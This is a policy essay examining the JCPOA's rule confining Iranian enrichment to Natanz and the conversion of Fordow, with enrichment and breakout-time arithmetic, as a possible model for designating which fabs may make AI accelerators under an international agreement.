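# The Natanz-only rule and the conversion of Fordow as a model for designated AI chip fabs

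## What do an enrichment plant and a chip fab have in common?

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme that Iran concluded on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Much of it limits how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran could have, and for how many years. It also contained rules about places. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, and it had to turn a second plant, Fordow, into a research centre with no uranium in it.

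Researchers who study how governments might control advanced AI have proposed monitoring the factories that make AI chips. Rules about where production is allowed might be useful for chips, as they are for enrichment. An agreement could name the factories that may make AI chips and bar the others from making them. The two industries are similar in that the same machines can make an ordinary product or a restricted one, but the comparison is imperfect, partly because the physics differs.

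### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in weight and hardly at all in chemistry. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the one that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to 3–5% for a typical power reactor and to about 90% for a bomb.

The usual machine for this is the gas centrifuge. Its rotor spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas so little that operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each centrifuge passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back. The JCPOA let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz. According to the Arms Control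 Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*, these were in 30 cascades, which works out to about 170 centrifuges per cascade.

The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains. The permitted product is also much closer to the forbidden one than the percentages suggest. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren calculates the work required in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of the effort needed to separate isotopes. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes about 232 kilograms of natural uranium. Enriching that uranium to 5% takes about 144 SWU and leaves only 19.7 kilograms, because the plant has already discarded most of the unwanted uranium-238. Going from 5% to 93%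 takes another 58 SWU, so 71% of the work is done by the time the uranium is ordinary reactor fuel.

The scale of civil enrichment makes the problem worse. One large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU of enrichment a year. An implosion bomb, the more efficient type, needs perhaps 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, or about 5,000 SWU, so a plant big enough to supply one reactor could supply nearly thirty bombs a year. It is hard to see how a country could have a civil enrichment industry that was large enough to be useful but too small to make weapons.

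Negotiators therefore needed some measure of how close a given programme was to a bomb, and they used breakout time: how long a state would need, once it had decided to do so, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Parsing the Iran Deal*, give the US government's estimates as two to three months before the deal and twelve months under it. The second figure is easy to check roughly. Iran's oldest centrifuges deliver 0.8 to 1 SWU a year each on Holdren's figures, so 5,060 of them deliver between 4,000 and 5,000, which is about one bomb's worth a year from natural uranium. (Iran's permitted stock of low-enriched uranium would shorten this somewhat, and the official estimate had assumptions of its own, so the match should not be pressed.)

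Breakout time is only the time needed to produce enough enriched gas for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to these calculations, estimates that turning the gas into a weapon would take another several months or longer. More important for a rule about sites, the one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use plants inspectors already knew about. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants.

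### Natanz, Fordow and the bargain of 2015

Natanz, in central Iran, is the country's largest enrichment site. It has an industrial plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges and a smaller pilot plant beside it. Iran built the site in secret, and an Iranian dissident group exposed it in 2002.

Fordow, near Qom, lies under a mountain and has room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, while Iran was still building it. According to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023), many suspected a military purpose because the plant was secret, fortified and too small to meet Iran's energy needs.

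Under the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges, its enrichment level (3.67%) and its stock of enriched uranium (300 kilograms), along with the rules about the two sites. It also accepted closer inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In exchange, the other parties lifted most of the sanctions they had imposed over the nuclear programme. The deal included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran seriously failed to meet its commitments. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding its limits.

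### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators in data centers are graphics processors, or GPUs. Production starts at a design firm, where engineers work out the circuits and their layout in software. A specialist workshop then writes the layout onto a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

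The masks go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines there coat the wafer, use light to transfer a mask's pattern to the coating, etch the pattern into the material beneath, and repeat the cycle for the next layer. Processing a wafer takes months. The most advanced chips come from leading-edge lines, the tools within a fab that run the newest manufacturing processes. The finest layers of these chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

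Wafers leave the line full of processor dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the computing. To make an accelerator, manufacturers usually combine these dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce in their own fabs by stacking memory dies. In a step called advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a base with very dense wiring, so that data can move between them fast enough. Technicians test the dies on the wafer and the finished units after packaging, and the good units go onto boards and into servers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put this whole chain under monitoring, from the fabrication of memory and processors to final assembly.

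A rule could name packaging plants or memory fabs as easily as processor fabs, but processor fabs are the most like enrichment plants. A leading-edge line that makes accelerators can make phone processors with largely the same tools and a different set of masks, much as an operator can use the same centrifuges for two purposes by connecting them differently.

Enrichment plants and chip fabs differ in what they produce. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, whereas nobody can turn a phone processor into an accelerator. A fab that makes only phone chips for five years therefore builds up no stock of half-made accelerators, and any head start it has comes from its tools and trained staff. The quantities that matter also differ greatly. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one explosive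 device, so even a small diversion is serious. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of accelerators working together, so it would matter very little if inspectors missed a few dozen.

Yearly production matters because the computing power the world can add in a year is at most that of the accelerators made that year plus any held in warehouses. Production also determines the total in the long run, since old units drop out of service. If fabs made one million accelerators a year and each stayed in service for five years, the number in use would level off at five million. *If Anyone Builds It*, a website with notes on a draft AI treaty, gives the useful life of an AI chip as only a few years and therefore recommends tighter restrictions on chip-making equipment than on the chips. AI capability can still rise with a fixed number of chips, because each new generation of accelerators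 does more per unit and better software gets more out of the same machines.

### A cap and a site rule

There are two ways to restrict that production: a cap on how many accelerators anyone may make, and a site rule that limits where they may make them.

The JCPOA had both site rules and caps, and the caps were mainly responsible for the twelve-month breakout time. More than 15,000 of Iran's roughly 19,000 centrifuges were already at Natanz before the deal. Under a site rule alone, Iran could have kept all of those running and moved the rest there, and breakout time would have stayed at a few months. The Congressional Research Service attributes the one-year figure to the limits on enrichment capacity and the uranium stockpile. Similarly, a chip agreement that only named three fabs would not limit how much they produced or how large they grew.

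A site rule is therefore worth having only for what it adds to a cap, and the main thing it could add is easier checking. To check a cap, inspectors need to know how many dies work, since some are always faulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fab processes 10,000 accelerator wafers a month with sixty large dies on each, or 7.2 million dies a year. If the operator reports that 60% of them work when the true share is 65%, the count misses 360,000 good dies a year, even if every wafer is declared. Under a cap alone, inspectors would need to do this accounting at every fab that makes accelerators, whereas a site rule limits it to the few on the list.

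At all the other leading-edge lines, inspectors only have to check that no accelerators are being made. They do not need to know how many wafers went through or what share of the dies worked, because a single accelerator wafer is a violation, just as any amount of uranium in a centrifuge at Fordow would have been. Fewer places therefore need careful measurement, though inspectors still have to visit every line. This approach assumes that inspectors see enough of what passes through each line and can recognise an accelerator.

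Existing proposals for AI agreements come close to designating which fabs may make AI chips, but don't quite do so. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to check that they make no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorised designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would use inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees to confirm a fab's claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production. Under *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a fab that nobody can track must stop production. That comes closest to a site rule, but any fab that accepted tracking would qualify, so the list could grow to include every fab. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a fallback ban on all new AI chips, with checks that chip plants make only other kinds. A designated list lies between these last two proposals,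 because it allows some fabs to make accelerators and bars the rest, however well inspectors can monitor them.

The question is whether an international agreement could name the fabs that may make AI accelerators, ban every other known leading-edge line from making them, and give its parties good reason to believe that the ban is being followed. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the JCPOA, rules out treating the deal's provisions as a precedent for any other state. The JCPOA therefore doesn't help as law, but it is useful as a case in which governments wrote such rules down and then tried to apply them.

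Three kinds of site need separate names because inspectors would look for something different at each. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) similarly divides the agency's aims in most states into detecting the diversion of material from known plants, undeclared production at known plants, and undeclared activity anywhere in the country.

| Kind of site | Status under the agreement | What inspectors look for | Nearest counterpart in Iran |
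|---|---|---|---|
| Designated fab | May make accelerators | Accelerators missing from the records | Natanz under the JCPOA |
| Barred line | Known to inspectors; may make other chips | Any accelerator at all | Fordow under the JCPOA |
| Covert fab | Hidden from inspectors | The fab itself | Fordow before September 2009 |

Secret chip fabs look easier to prevent than secret enrichment plants. Iran built both of its enrichment plants in secret, and by Holdren's figures the modern centrifuges needed to supply a large power reactor draw only about two megawatts of electricity. A leading-edge fab is an enormous building full of machines from a handful of suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* calls a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible at present because of the size and complexity involved. That judgement is about today's technology, and it would have to remain true for 15 years to support a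 site rule meant to last that long.

In IAEA usage, an undeclared facility is one that a state had a duty to report to the agency but did not. A declared plant is therefore one that the state has reported, whether or not it may enrich uranium. Iran declared Fordow only in 2009, and under the JCPOA the plant remained declared but Iran could not enrich uranium there. A barred line would likewise be declared to inspectors and open to their visits, but it would not be on the list of fabs that may make accelerators.

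## What exactly did the deal say about where Iran could enrich?

The Natanz-only rule is a single sentence in paragraph 72 of Annex I, the JCPOA's technical annex, which the UN Security Council reproduced in Resolution 2231. It makes Natanz the "sole location" for uranium enrichment and related work, such as research under IAEA safeguards, for 15 years.

On its own, that sentence would have let Iran fill a new hall with centrifuges and keep uranium out of it until it was ready to start, or describe a second centrifuge plant as a factory for medical isotopes. Other paragraphs of the annex rule out both by tying particular activities to particular places, in each case for 15 years.

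| Activity | Where Iran could do it | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium, and research on enrichment | Natanz | 72 |
| Installing gas centrifuges or enrichment equipment for any purpose | Only the places named in the deal, for the uses named there | 31 |
| Testing centrifuges with uranium | The pilot plant at Natanz | 40 |
| Testing centrifuges mechanically, without uranium | The pilot plant and the Tehran Research Centre | 40 |
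| Separating stable isotopes with centrifuges | Fordow | 50 |

Paragraph 31 probably matters most because it covers equipment. Centrifuges outside the named places, or the pipework and other infrastructure they need, would have been a breach before any uranium arrived. To show a breach of paragraph 72, inspectors would need evidence that someone had enriched uranium or done enrichment research.

The deal's paragraph on stable isotopes, the non-radioactive forms of an element, let Iran separate them only at Fordow, with some related testing at its declared centrifuge workshops. Hospitals and laboratories use some of these isotopes in purified form, and centrifuges can separate them much as they separate uranium. Isotope work would otherwise have been Iran's most plausible excuse for a centrifuge plant anywhere else.

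"Natanz-only" slightly overstates the rule for research, since engineers could spin empty centrifuges in Tehran and model new ones on computers at universities. Paragraph 31 covers only gas centrifuges, and Perkovich and colleagues point out that Iran could have taken up laser enrichment after ten years. Paragraph 72 covers enrichment by any method, so it would still have kept that work at Natanz for another five years. Iran also could not simply have moved the work abroad, because under paragraph 73 it needed approval from the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's participants, before doing any enrichment work with another country.

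Suppose intelligence agencies had found 200 of Iran's first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges in an undeclared warehouse. They would have added less than 4% to the capacity of the 5,060 at Natanz. If the deal had only capped the total, Iran could have claimed that it had switched off 200 machines at Natanz to compensate, and inspectors would have had to count the machines at both places to establish a violation. Under the site rule, the 200 machines would have been a violation regardless of how much they produced.

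The parallel with chip fabs is weak here. Centrifuges of this kind have little use except separating isotopes, so Iran could keep them at a few sites without giving up much other industry. The lithography machines on a leading-edge line also make phone processors, so an agreement could not confine them to a few designated fabs without closing the other leading-edge lines. A rule for AI accelerators could copy paragraph 72, which restricts an activity, but not paragraph 31, which restricts the machines.

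### Inspection at Natanz and elsewhere

With all enrichment at Natanz, the IAEA could concentrate its people and instruments there. Iran had to give inspectors daily access, if they asked, to the relevant buildings, including all parts of the industrial plant and the pilot plant. It agreed to instruments that measure enrichment while the plant is running and to seals that report their status electronically. It also agreed to raise the number of inspectors cleared to work in the country to between 130 and 150. Perkovich and colleagues expected the IAEA to detect cheating on the enrichment limits at any declared plant with high confidence.

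Because the deal allowed enrichment at only one site, inspectors also needed a way to detect it anywhere else in the country, which was harder. They were to do this partly by tracking centrifuge parts. For 20 years, the IAEA was to keep an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, which are components of the spinning part of a centrifuge, and monitor the equipment that made them, so a secret plant would also have needed a secret supply of components.

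Paragraphs 74 to 78 set out a procedure for inspecting suspect sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not settle the matter, the agency could request access, giving its reasons in writing. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they could not agree, the Joint Commission had up to 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had 3 more days to do it. This adds up to 24 days from the request for access, but the whole process could take longer because these paragraphs set no deadline for the questions and answers before the request.

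The Joint Commission had eight members and could decide by five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five of the votes, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China as long as the United States stayed in the deal. If Iran still refused, any of the other participants could start the deal's dispute procedure. That took up to 35 days (or longer if everyone agreed to extend it), followed by 30 days at the Security Council before UN sanctions returned. The whole process, from the request for access to the return of sanctions, would then take about 89 days, or a quarter of the twelve-month breakout time.

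Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, thought establishing almost any violation would also probably take several months, even without hidden plants. Technical experts have to reach a judgement, political leaders have to accept it, and then they have to persuade other governments. Olli Heinonen had run the IAEA's safeguards department, so the estimate deserves some weight.

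American opponents of the deal particularly attacked the 24-day deadline. They wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere" or at least a shorter deadline, according to *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024), a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center. Perkovich and colleagues considered it extremely unlikely, in most cases, that Iran could remove the evidence of work with nuclear material in 24 days. They were less confident that evidence of other work, such as tests of detonators, would remain.

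This made small breaches of the site rule harder to detect. A workshop where engineers had spun a few centrifuges without uranium would have breached the annex, but it would contain no uranium traces, and Iran might well have emptied it in three weeks. A hall with thousands of machines would be much harder to clear unnoticed. The Belfer Center guide similarly says that the deal improved the odds of finding a secret enrichment plant but was less likely to expose smaller cheating, such as secret research on advanced centrifuges. It adds that detection depends heavily on good intelligence. The IAEA had to give reasons for each request, and Perkovich and colleagues warned that timely intelligence it could use for that purpose might be hard to obtain.

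### How the parties settled on one site

Neither side had asked for this arrangement at first. At talks in Baghdad in May 2012, the six powers proposed that Iran shut Fordow. Iran wanted an enrichment industry, and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in July 2014 that the country would eventually need a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year, about forty times what the 5,060 machines at Natanz could deliver. The United States wanted a breakout time of at least a year, which it thought long enough to detect a violation and respond by diplomacy or force.

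The preface to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015; "E3/EU+3" is the deal's name for the six powers and the EU) still shows traces of both positions. In it, Iran described the limits as a stage on the way to a commercial programme, while the other parties described them as a way to gain confidence in Iran's intentions.

The parties agreed on the outline in Lausanne on 2 April 2015, and two accounts of it appeared, both of which placed enrichment at Natanz. Mogherini and Zarif (2015), in *Joint Statement by EU High Representative Federica Mogherini and Iranian Foreign Minister*, announced that there would be "no other enrichment facility than Natanz" and that Fordow would become a research centre. They did not say how many centrifuges Iran could run or how long the limits would last. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Regarding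 the Islamic Republic* specified that 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would enrich uranium at Natanz for ten years, that Iran would build no new enrichment plants for 15 years, and that it would not enrich at Fordow for at least 15 years.

The July text went a little further than the outline. It gave the Natanz-only rule its own 15-year term, whereas the White House had listed a ban on new plants. It also tightened the rule on what Iran could keep at Fordow. Both April accounts barred "fissile material", which usually means material that can sustain a chain reaction, such as enriched uranium. The annex bars all nuclear material, including natural uranium, so Iran could not have kept feedstock beside the centrifuges that remained at Fordow.

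Those centrifuges were a compromise, and the deal's opponents in the United States still wanted none at Fordow and fewer at Natanz.

### What Fordow added to breakout time

Fordow would not have made a large difference to how fast Iran could produce material for a bomb, though the argument over the plant suggests it would. We can calculate this from how much separative work one bomb takes and how much one centrifuge does in a year.

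The SWU has an exact definition. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each, then

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

The function V is zero for an even mix of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, so the formula compares how well separated the material is before and after enrichment.

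Heinonen and Henderson estimate that one bomb takes 5,000 SWU of enrichment work, based on 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90% or more. That is a reasonable round number, since the formula gives about 5,400 SWU if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235 and about 4,700 if it contains 0.4%. Leaving 0.4% in the waste takes less work but uses roughly 8 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 6.

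The output of an IR-1 is less certain. According to Heinonen and Henderson, analysts reported that Washington assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Tehran 0.66. An excerpt of performance data from The Washington Institute gives averages of 0.75 to 1 for the machines at Natanz and Fordow. At 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 machines would do 4,554 SWU a year and need about 13 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. If Iran also used the 1,044 machines left at Fordow, its 6,104 machines would do 5,494 SWU a year and need about 11 months. The 11-month figure is generous to Iran because it assumes the Fordow machines are ready to enrich uranium on the first day.

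Both figures assume that Iran starts from natural uranium, and a stock of low-enriched uranium would shorten them. The deal allowed Iran 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%. By the same formula, producing that gas takes 790 to 940 SWU, again depending on the waste. Using it would cut the 13 months at Natanz to about 11, and the 11 months with Fordow to about 9, if Iran lost no time in rearranging its cascades. A Belfer Center policy brief describes the 300-kilogram limit as calculated to put breakout time at one year. The estimates here are about as close to that as one could expect, given the uncertainty in the inputs.

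A larger stock of low-enriched gas would have made breakout much faster. In *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, Lincy and Milhollin (2015) assumed a smaller bomb and a less productive centrifuge, and their results from natural uranium are close to those above. They also calculated breakout times for a plant that had all the low-enriched gas it needed for one bomb, which they put at 1,053 kilograms. That is more than three times what the deal allowed, and Iran had about 8,300 kilograms in November 2015.

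| Assumptions | Natanz alone (5,060 machines) | Natanz and Fordow (6,104 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 SWU per machine, 5,000 SWU per bomb, natural uranium | 13 months | 11 months |
| The same, with the permitted 300 kg of low-enriched gas | About 11 months | About 9 months |
| Lincy and Milhollin: 0.79 SWU per machine, 4,000 SWU per bomb, natural uranium | 12 months | 10 months |
| The same, with 1,053 kg of low-enriched gas | 2.9 months | 2.4 months |

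Fordow's machines save Iran little more than two months in any of these cases. Uncertainty about how well an IR-1 works changes the estimate by more than that. At Tehran's figure of 0.66 SWU, Natanz alone would need 18 months. Heinonen and Henderson derive 1.3 SWU from remarks by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and at that rate Natanz would need about nine months. Their own estimate is seven or eight months, which fits only if the machines at Fordow are included. The 1,044 machines at Fordow, working alone from natural uranium, would need more than five years.

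The main reason to keep enrichment out of Fordow was that the plant was hard to attack. Suppose the deal had let Iran put 3,000 of its 5,060 permitted machines there, which is about as many as the plant can hold. The calculated breakout time would still have been 13 months, because the calculation ignores where centrifuges are located. But those months were valuable because they gave other governments time to stop Iran, by force if necessary, and those governments could do less against machines under a mountain. Perkovich and colleagues describe Fordow as a potential hard-to-target location for enrichment, and say the main benefit of the Fordow provisions was that Iran lost the site for that purpose. The Belfer Center guide likewise describes a sudden dash for a bomb as unlikely even after 15 years, because Iran's declared plants would still be open to attack.

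### The single facility in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments had written a one-site rule before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous agents, including sarin and mustard gas. A member state may make these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks, and may never hold more than one tonne in total. With some exceptions, it must make them at a "single small-scale facility" that it has declared to inspectors.

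The convention also limits that facility's physical capacity. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500 litres. An inspector can check a vessel's size in a single visit, without knowing how often it is used. As small exceptions, a state may have one more facility that makes up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and other sites may make limited amounts for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.

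This is a better model for chips than the JCPOA in one respect, because every member state accepts the same rule, whereas only Iran accepted the Natanz-only rule. But it is much worse on scale. A tonne of these agents is enough for any country's legitimate needs, so confining production to one small plant barely restricts legitimate use. AI accelerators are a mass-market product, and an agreement that kept designated fabs similarly small would amount to a near-ban.

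### What the no-precedent clause rules out

Under paragraph xi of the preamble, the deal's provisions apply only between Iran and the other parties and "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state", for the principles of international law, or for rights and duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Paragraph 27 of the Security Council's resolution contains a similar clause, which was to stay in force even if UN sanctions on Iran returned.

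The clause prevents anyone from arguing that Iran's agreement to enrich at only one site obliges other states to do the same. It also prevents states from citing Iran's permission to enrich as proof that the NPT gives every state a right to do so, a point on which governments disagree. The text also calls Iran's measures voluntary, which makes it harder to derive a general duty from them.

The clause is weaker politically. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, a critical commentary, contrasts paragraph xi with paragraph iv, which promises to treat Iran's programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. It predicted that countries that had given up enrichment, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have reason to demand what Iran had received. A clause in a preamble cannot prevent such comparisons, and governments invited to accept a list of designated fabs would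 presumably look just as closely at what others had been allowed to keep.

The clause also does not stop governments from adopting a similar site rule in a new agreement, for uranium or for anything else. They would be bound by that rule because they had consented to it themselves, regardless of what Iran had accepted.

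## What did converting Fordow involve, and how much of it was done?

Because Iran could now enrich uranium only at Natanz, it was to turn Fordow into a research centre, where Russia would help it produce medical isotopes.

Converting a plant in this way should end the old activity, remove the equipment for it and put the plant to a new use. Enrichment at Fordow had stopped by January 2016, and within another year Iran had removed about 60% of the centrifuges along with the equipment that served them. But the new use barely got past experiments. Russia suspended its work in December 2019, before the planned isotope line was running.

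### How Fordow came to light

Iran told the IAEA about the plant in a letter of 21 September 2009, describing it as a pilot facility that would enrich uranium to no more than 5%. American officials thought Iran wrote only because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret (Crail, *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*). US intelligence agencies had known about the site for several years, but only in 2009 did they become highly confident that it was for enrichment. Four days after the letter, Obama, Sarkozy and Brown announced the discovery, and Obama called the plant's "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful programme (*Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009).

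Fordow's centrifuges, about 3,000 of them at 0.9 SWU a year each, would do 2,700 SWU of work a year, enough to fuel a large power reactor for about a week. The same plant would need a little under two years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. American officials thought it could make enough for "a bomb or two" every year, which is plausible only if Iran fed it uranium that another plant had already enriched to a few percent.

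Documents that Israel seized from an Iranian archive in 2018 suggest that this was the plan. *Summary of Report* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, sets out an analysis of them by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The Institute concludes that Iran began building the plant as early as 2002, as part of a nuclear weapons programme, to enrich uranium from about 3% to above 90%. It estimates that skipping the early stages of enrichment would roughly triple the output. By the calculation above, that comes to about one and a half bombs a year.

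The Institute also reports that on their first visit, in October 2009, inspectors found one hall with piping that matched Iran's declaration. In the other hall, workers were tearing the piping out and cutting into the rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium containers. Several inspectors suspected that the hall had been meant for weapons-grade uranium. Containers for highly enriched uranium have to be small because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. A plant for bomb material therefore needs less space at the feed end than one for reactor fuel.

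This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The Institute acknowledges that not everyone accepts the inspectors' reading and that some evidence contradicts it. The archive contains nothing on what Iran intended for the plant after it reorganised the weapons programme in 2003. American intelligence agencies believed in 2009 that Iran had halted that programme in 2003, and did not think the discovery of Fordow contradicted this. Iran has always said it designed the plant to produce only low-enriched uranium.

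Iran also denied that keeping Fordow secret had broken any rule. Its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, argued that a state had to report a new enrichment plant only six months before uranium arrived, which was the IAEA's older rule. In 2003 Iran had accepted a newer rule, which requires a report as soon as a state decides to build, but in March 2007 it announced a return to the older one. The IAEA's legal adviser said Iran could not make that change alone. If work on Fordow was under way before March 2007, as American officials said and the archive later indicated, Iran had broken the newer rule even by its own account of when that rule applied.

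According to Khlopkov (2025), *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists*, the Fordow plant is 80 metres below ground, inside a two-mile security perimeter ringed by anti-aircraft batteries. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in 2009 that Iran needed to spread out its facilities because it faced constant threats of attack. That may well be true, but the same depth would also protect the plant if Iran started making material for bombs. The plant began operating in December 2011 and by October 2015 had produced about 246 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to as much as 20%.

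### From closing the plant to converting it

The six powers had proposed in 2012 that Iran shut Fordow. Later talks stalled over the plant, according to the slides cited above, which Anton Khlopkov, the director of a Russian research institute, presented at a meeting of the Pugwash movement of scientists. Iran had invested heavily in Fordow and found its complete loss hard to accept, while Western governments would accept no enrichment there. They also rejected a proposal to keep it as a research site for testing advanced centrifuges, presumably because Iran would then have developed its best machines in its best-protected plant. By Khlopkov's account, the disagreement could have blocked the whole deal despite progress on everything else.

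The way out, he says, came from Zelenogorsk in Siberia. A plant there has enriched uranium with centrifuges since 1964 and has also produced stable isotopes since 1971. It makes 95 of them, from 19 chemical elements. This showed that an enrichment plant could do useful work with centrifuges and no uranium. Iran could keep Fordow open with some of its machines, and Western governments could still have zero enrichment there. (Khlopkov's slides are brief and date from ten years after the deal, and an account by an American or Iranian negotiator might give the credit to someone else.)

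The compromise left the Western worry about depth unresolved. Isotope production does not benefit from being under 80 metres of rock, and the converted plant would be just as hard to bomb as before. Western governments instead got a plant with fewer centrifuges and no uranium, which inspectors could visit every day.

### What had to go and what could stay

Paragraphs 44 to 51 of Annex I set out the terms. Fordow has two halls, which the annex calls wings, and Iran designed each for eight cascades, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*. Iran could keep 1,044 centrifuges there, in six cascades of 174, all in the same wing.

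| Part of the plant | What Iran had to do | Centrifuges left | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wing | Remove everything used for enrichment | 0 | 48 |
| Second wing, two cascades | Remove the centrifuges and most of the equipment around them | 0 | 47 |
| Second wing, two cascades that had never held uranium gas | Disconnect them from the gas supply and adapt them with Russia to make stable isotopes | 348 | 46.1 |
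| Second wing, two cascades | Stop them and leave them idle | 348 | 46.2 |
| Second wing, two cascades | Keep them spinning empty until the isotope line was ready, then stop them | 348 | 46.2 |

Iran had to strip the first wing in two stages. It removed the centrifuges first, along with the pipework for uranium gas, the stations where gas enters and leaves, and the electrical devices that control rotor speed. It could remove the cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and centrifuge mounting blocks later. All of it went into storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. The list for the two cascades removed from the second wing is almost the same but omits the mounting blocks, so Iran could apparently leave those in place.

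The four cascades that were to end up idle stayed nearly intact. Iran only had to remove the pipes that allowed it to link cascades together. These four cascades held 696 centrifuges, the same number that Iran had been using at Fordow to enrich uranium to 20% before the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces New Nuclear Violation*. The annex gives one practical use for them, replacing broken machines on the isotope line. But 696 is a lot of spares for a line of 348 machines, and Iran could have stored spares at Natanz, as it did for the enrichment plant there.

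Oddly, the deal's main text and its annex differ on which cascades spin. In the main text, the two isotope cascades spin and the other four are idle. In the annex, two of those four keep spinning, without uranium, until the isotope cascades are ready. Neither text gives a reason. Iran therefore did not have to switch off two working enrichment cascades until it and Russia had finished preparing the isotope cascades, for which the deal set no deadline.

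The isotope cascades needed a new gas and what the annex calls a "new cascade architecture", meaning a different way of connecting the machines. Russia and Iran were to install this architecture. First, Iran had to disconnect the cascades from the main uranium supply pipe and remove their own uranium pipework, except for one line that maintained the vacuum. That pipework stayed at Fordow in storage under IAEA monitoring, while other pipework removed from the plant went to Natanz.

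The ban on nuclear material at Fordow was hard to check because several years of enrichment had left traces of uranium that nobody could remove completely. An inspector who later found uranium on a surface would not know whether it was old. The annex therefore had the IAEA record how much uranium past operations had left behind, as a baseline. Anything beyond the baseline would suggest that Iran had brought in uranium since. Inspectors could visit regularly, and daily if they asked, to monitor the isotope work and check that there was no undeclared nuclear material.

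The plans for the rest of the research centre were much vaguer. Annex III mentions experiments with particle accelerators and nuclear astrophysics, the study of the nuclear reactions that power stars. A deep site has some value for this work because the rock blocks cosmic rays that would disturb the measurements. Iran was to invite proposals from other countries and hold an international workshop to review them, aiming to start joint projects "within a few years". The Joint Commission would learn about specific projects in advance but had no power to approve or reject them.

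### What inspectors verified

Iran started dismantling quite slowly. Starting on 18 October 2015, it removed 258 centrifuges from Fordow at about nine a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. It had about 2,700 installed there and could keep 1,044, so at that pace it would have finished in April 2016. It finished by 16 January, so it must have averaged about twice that pace overall.

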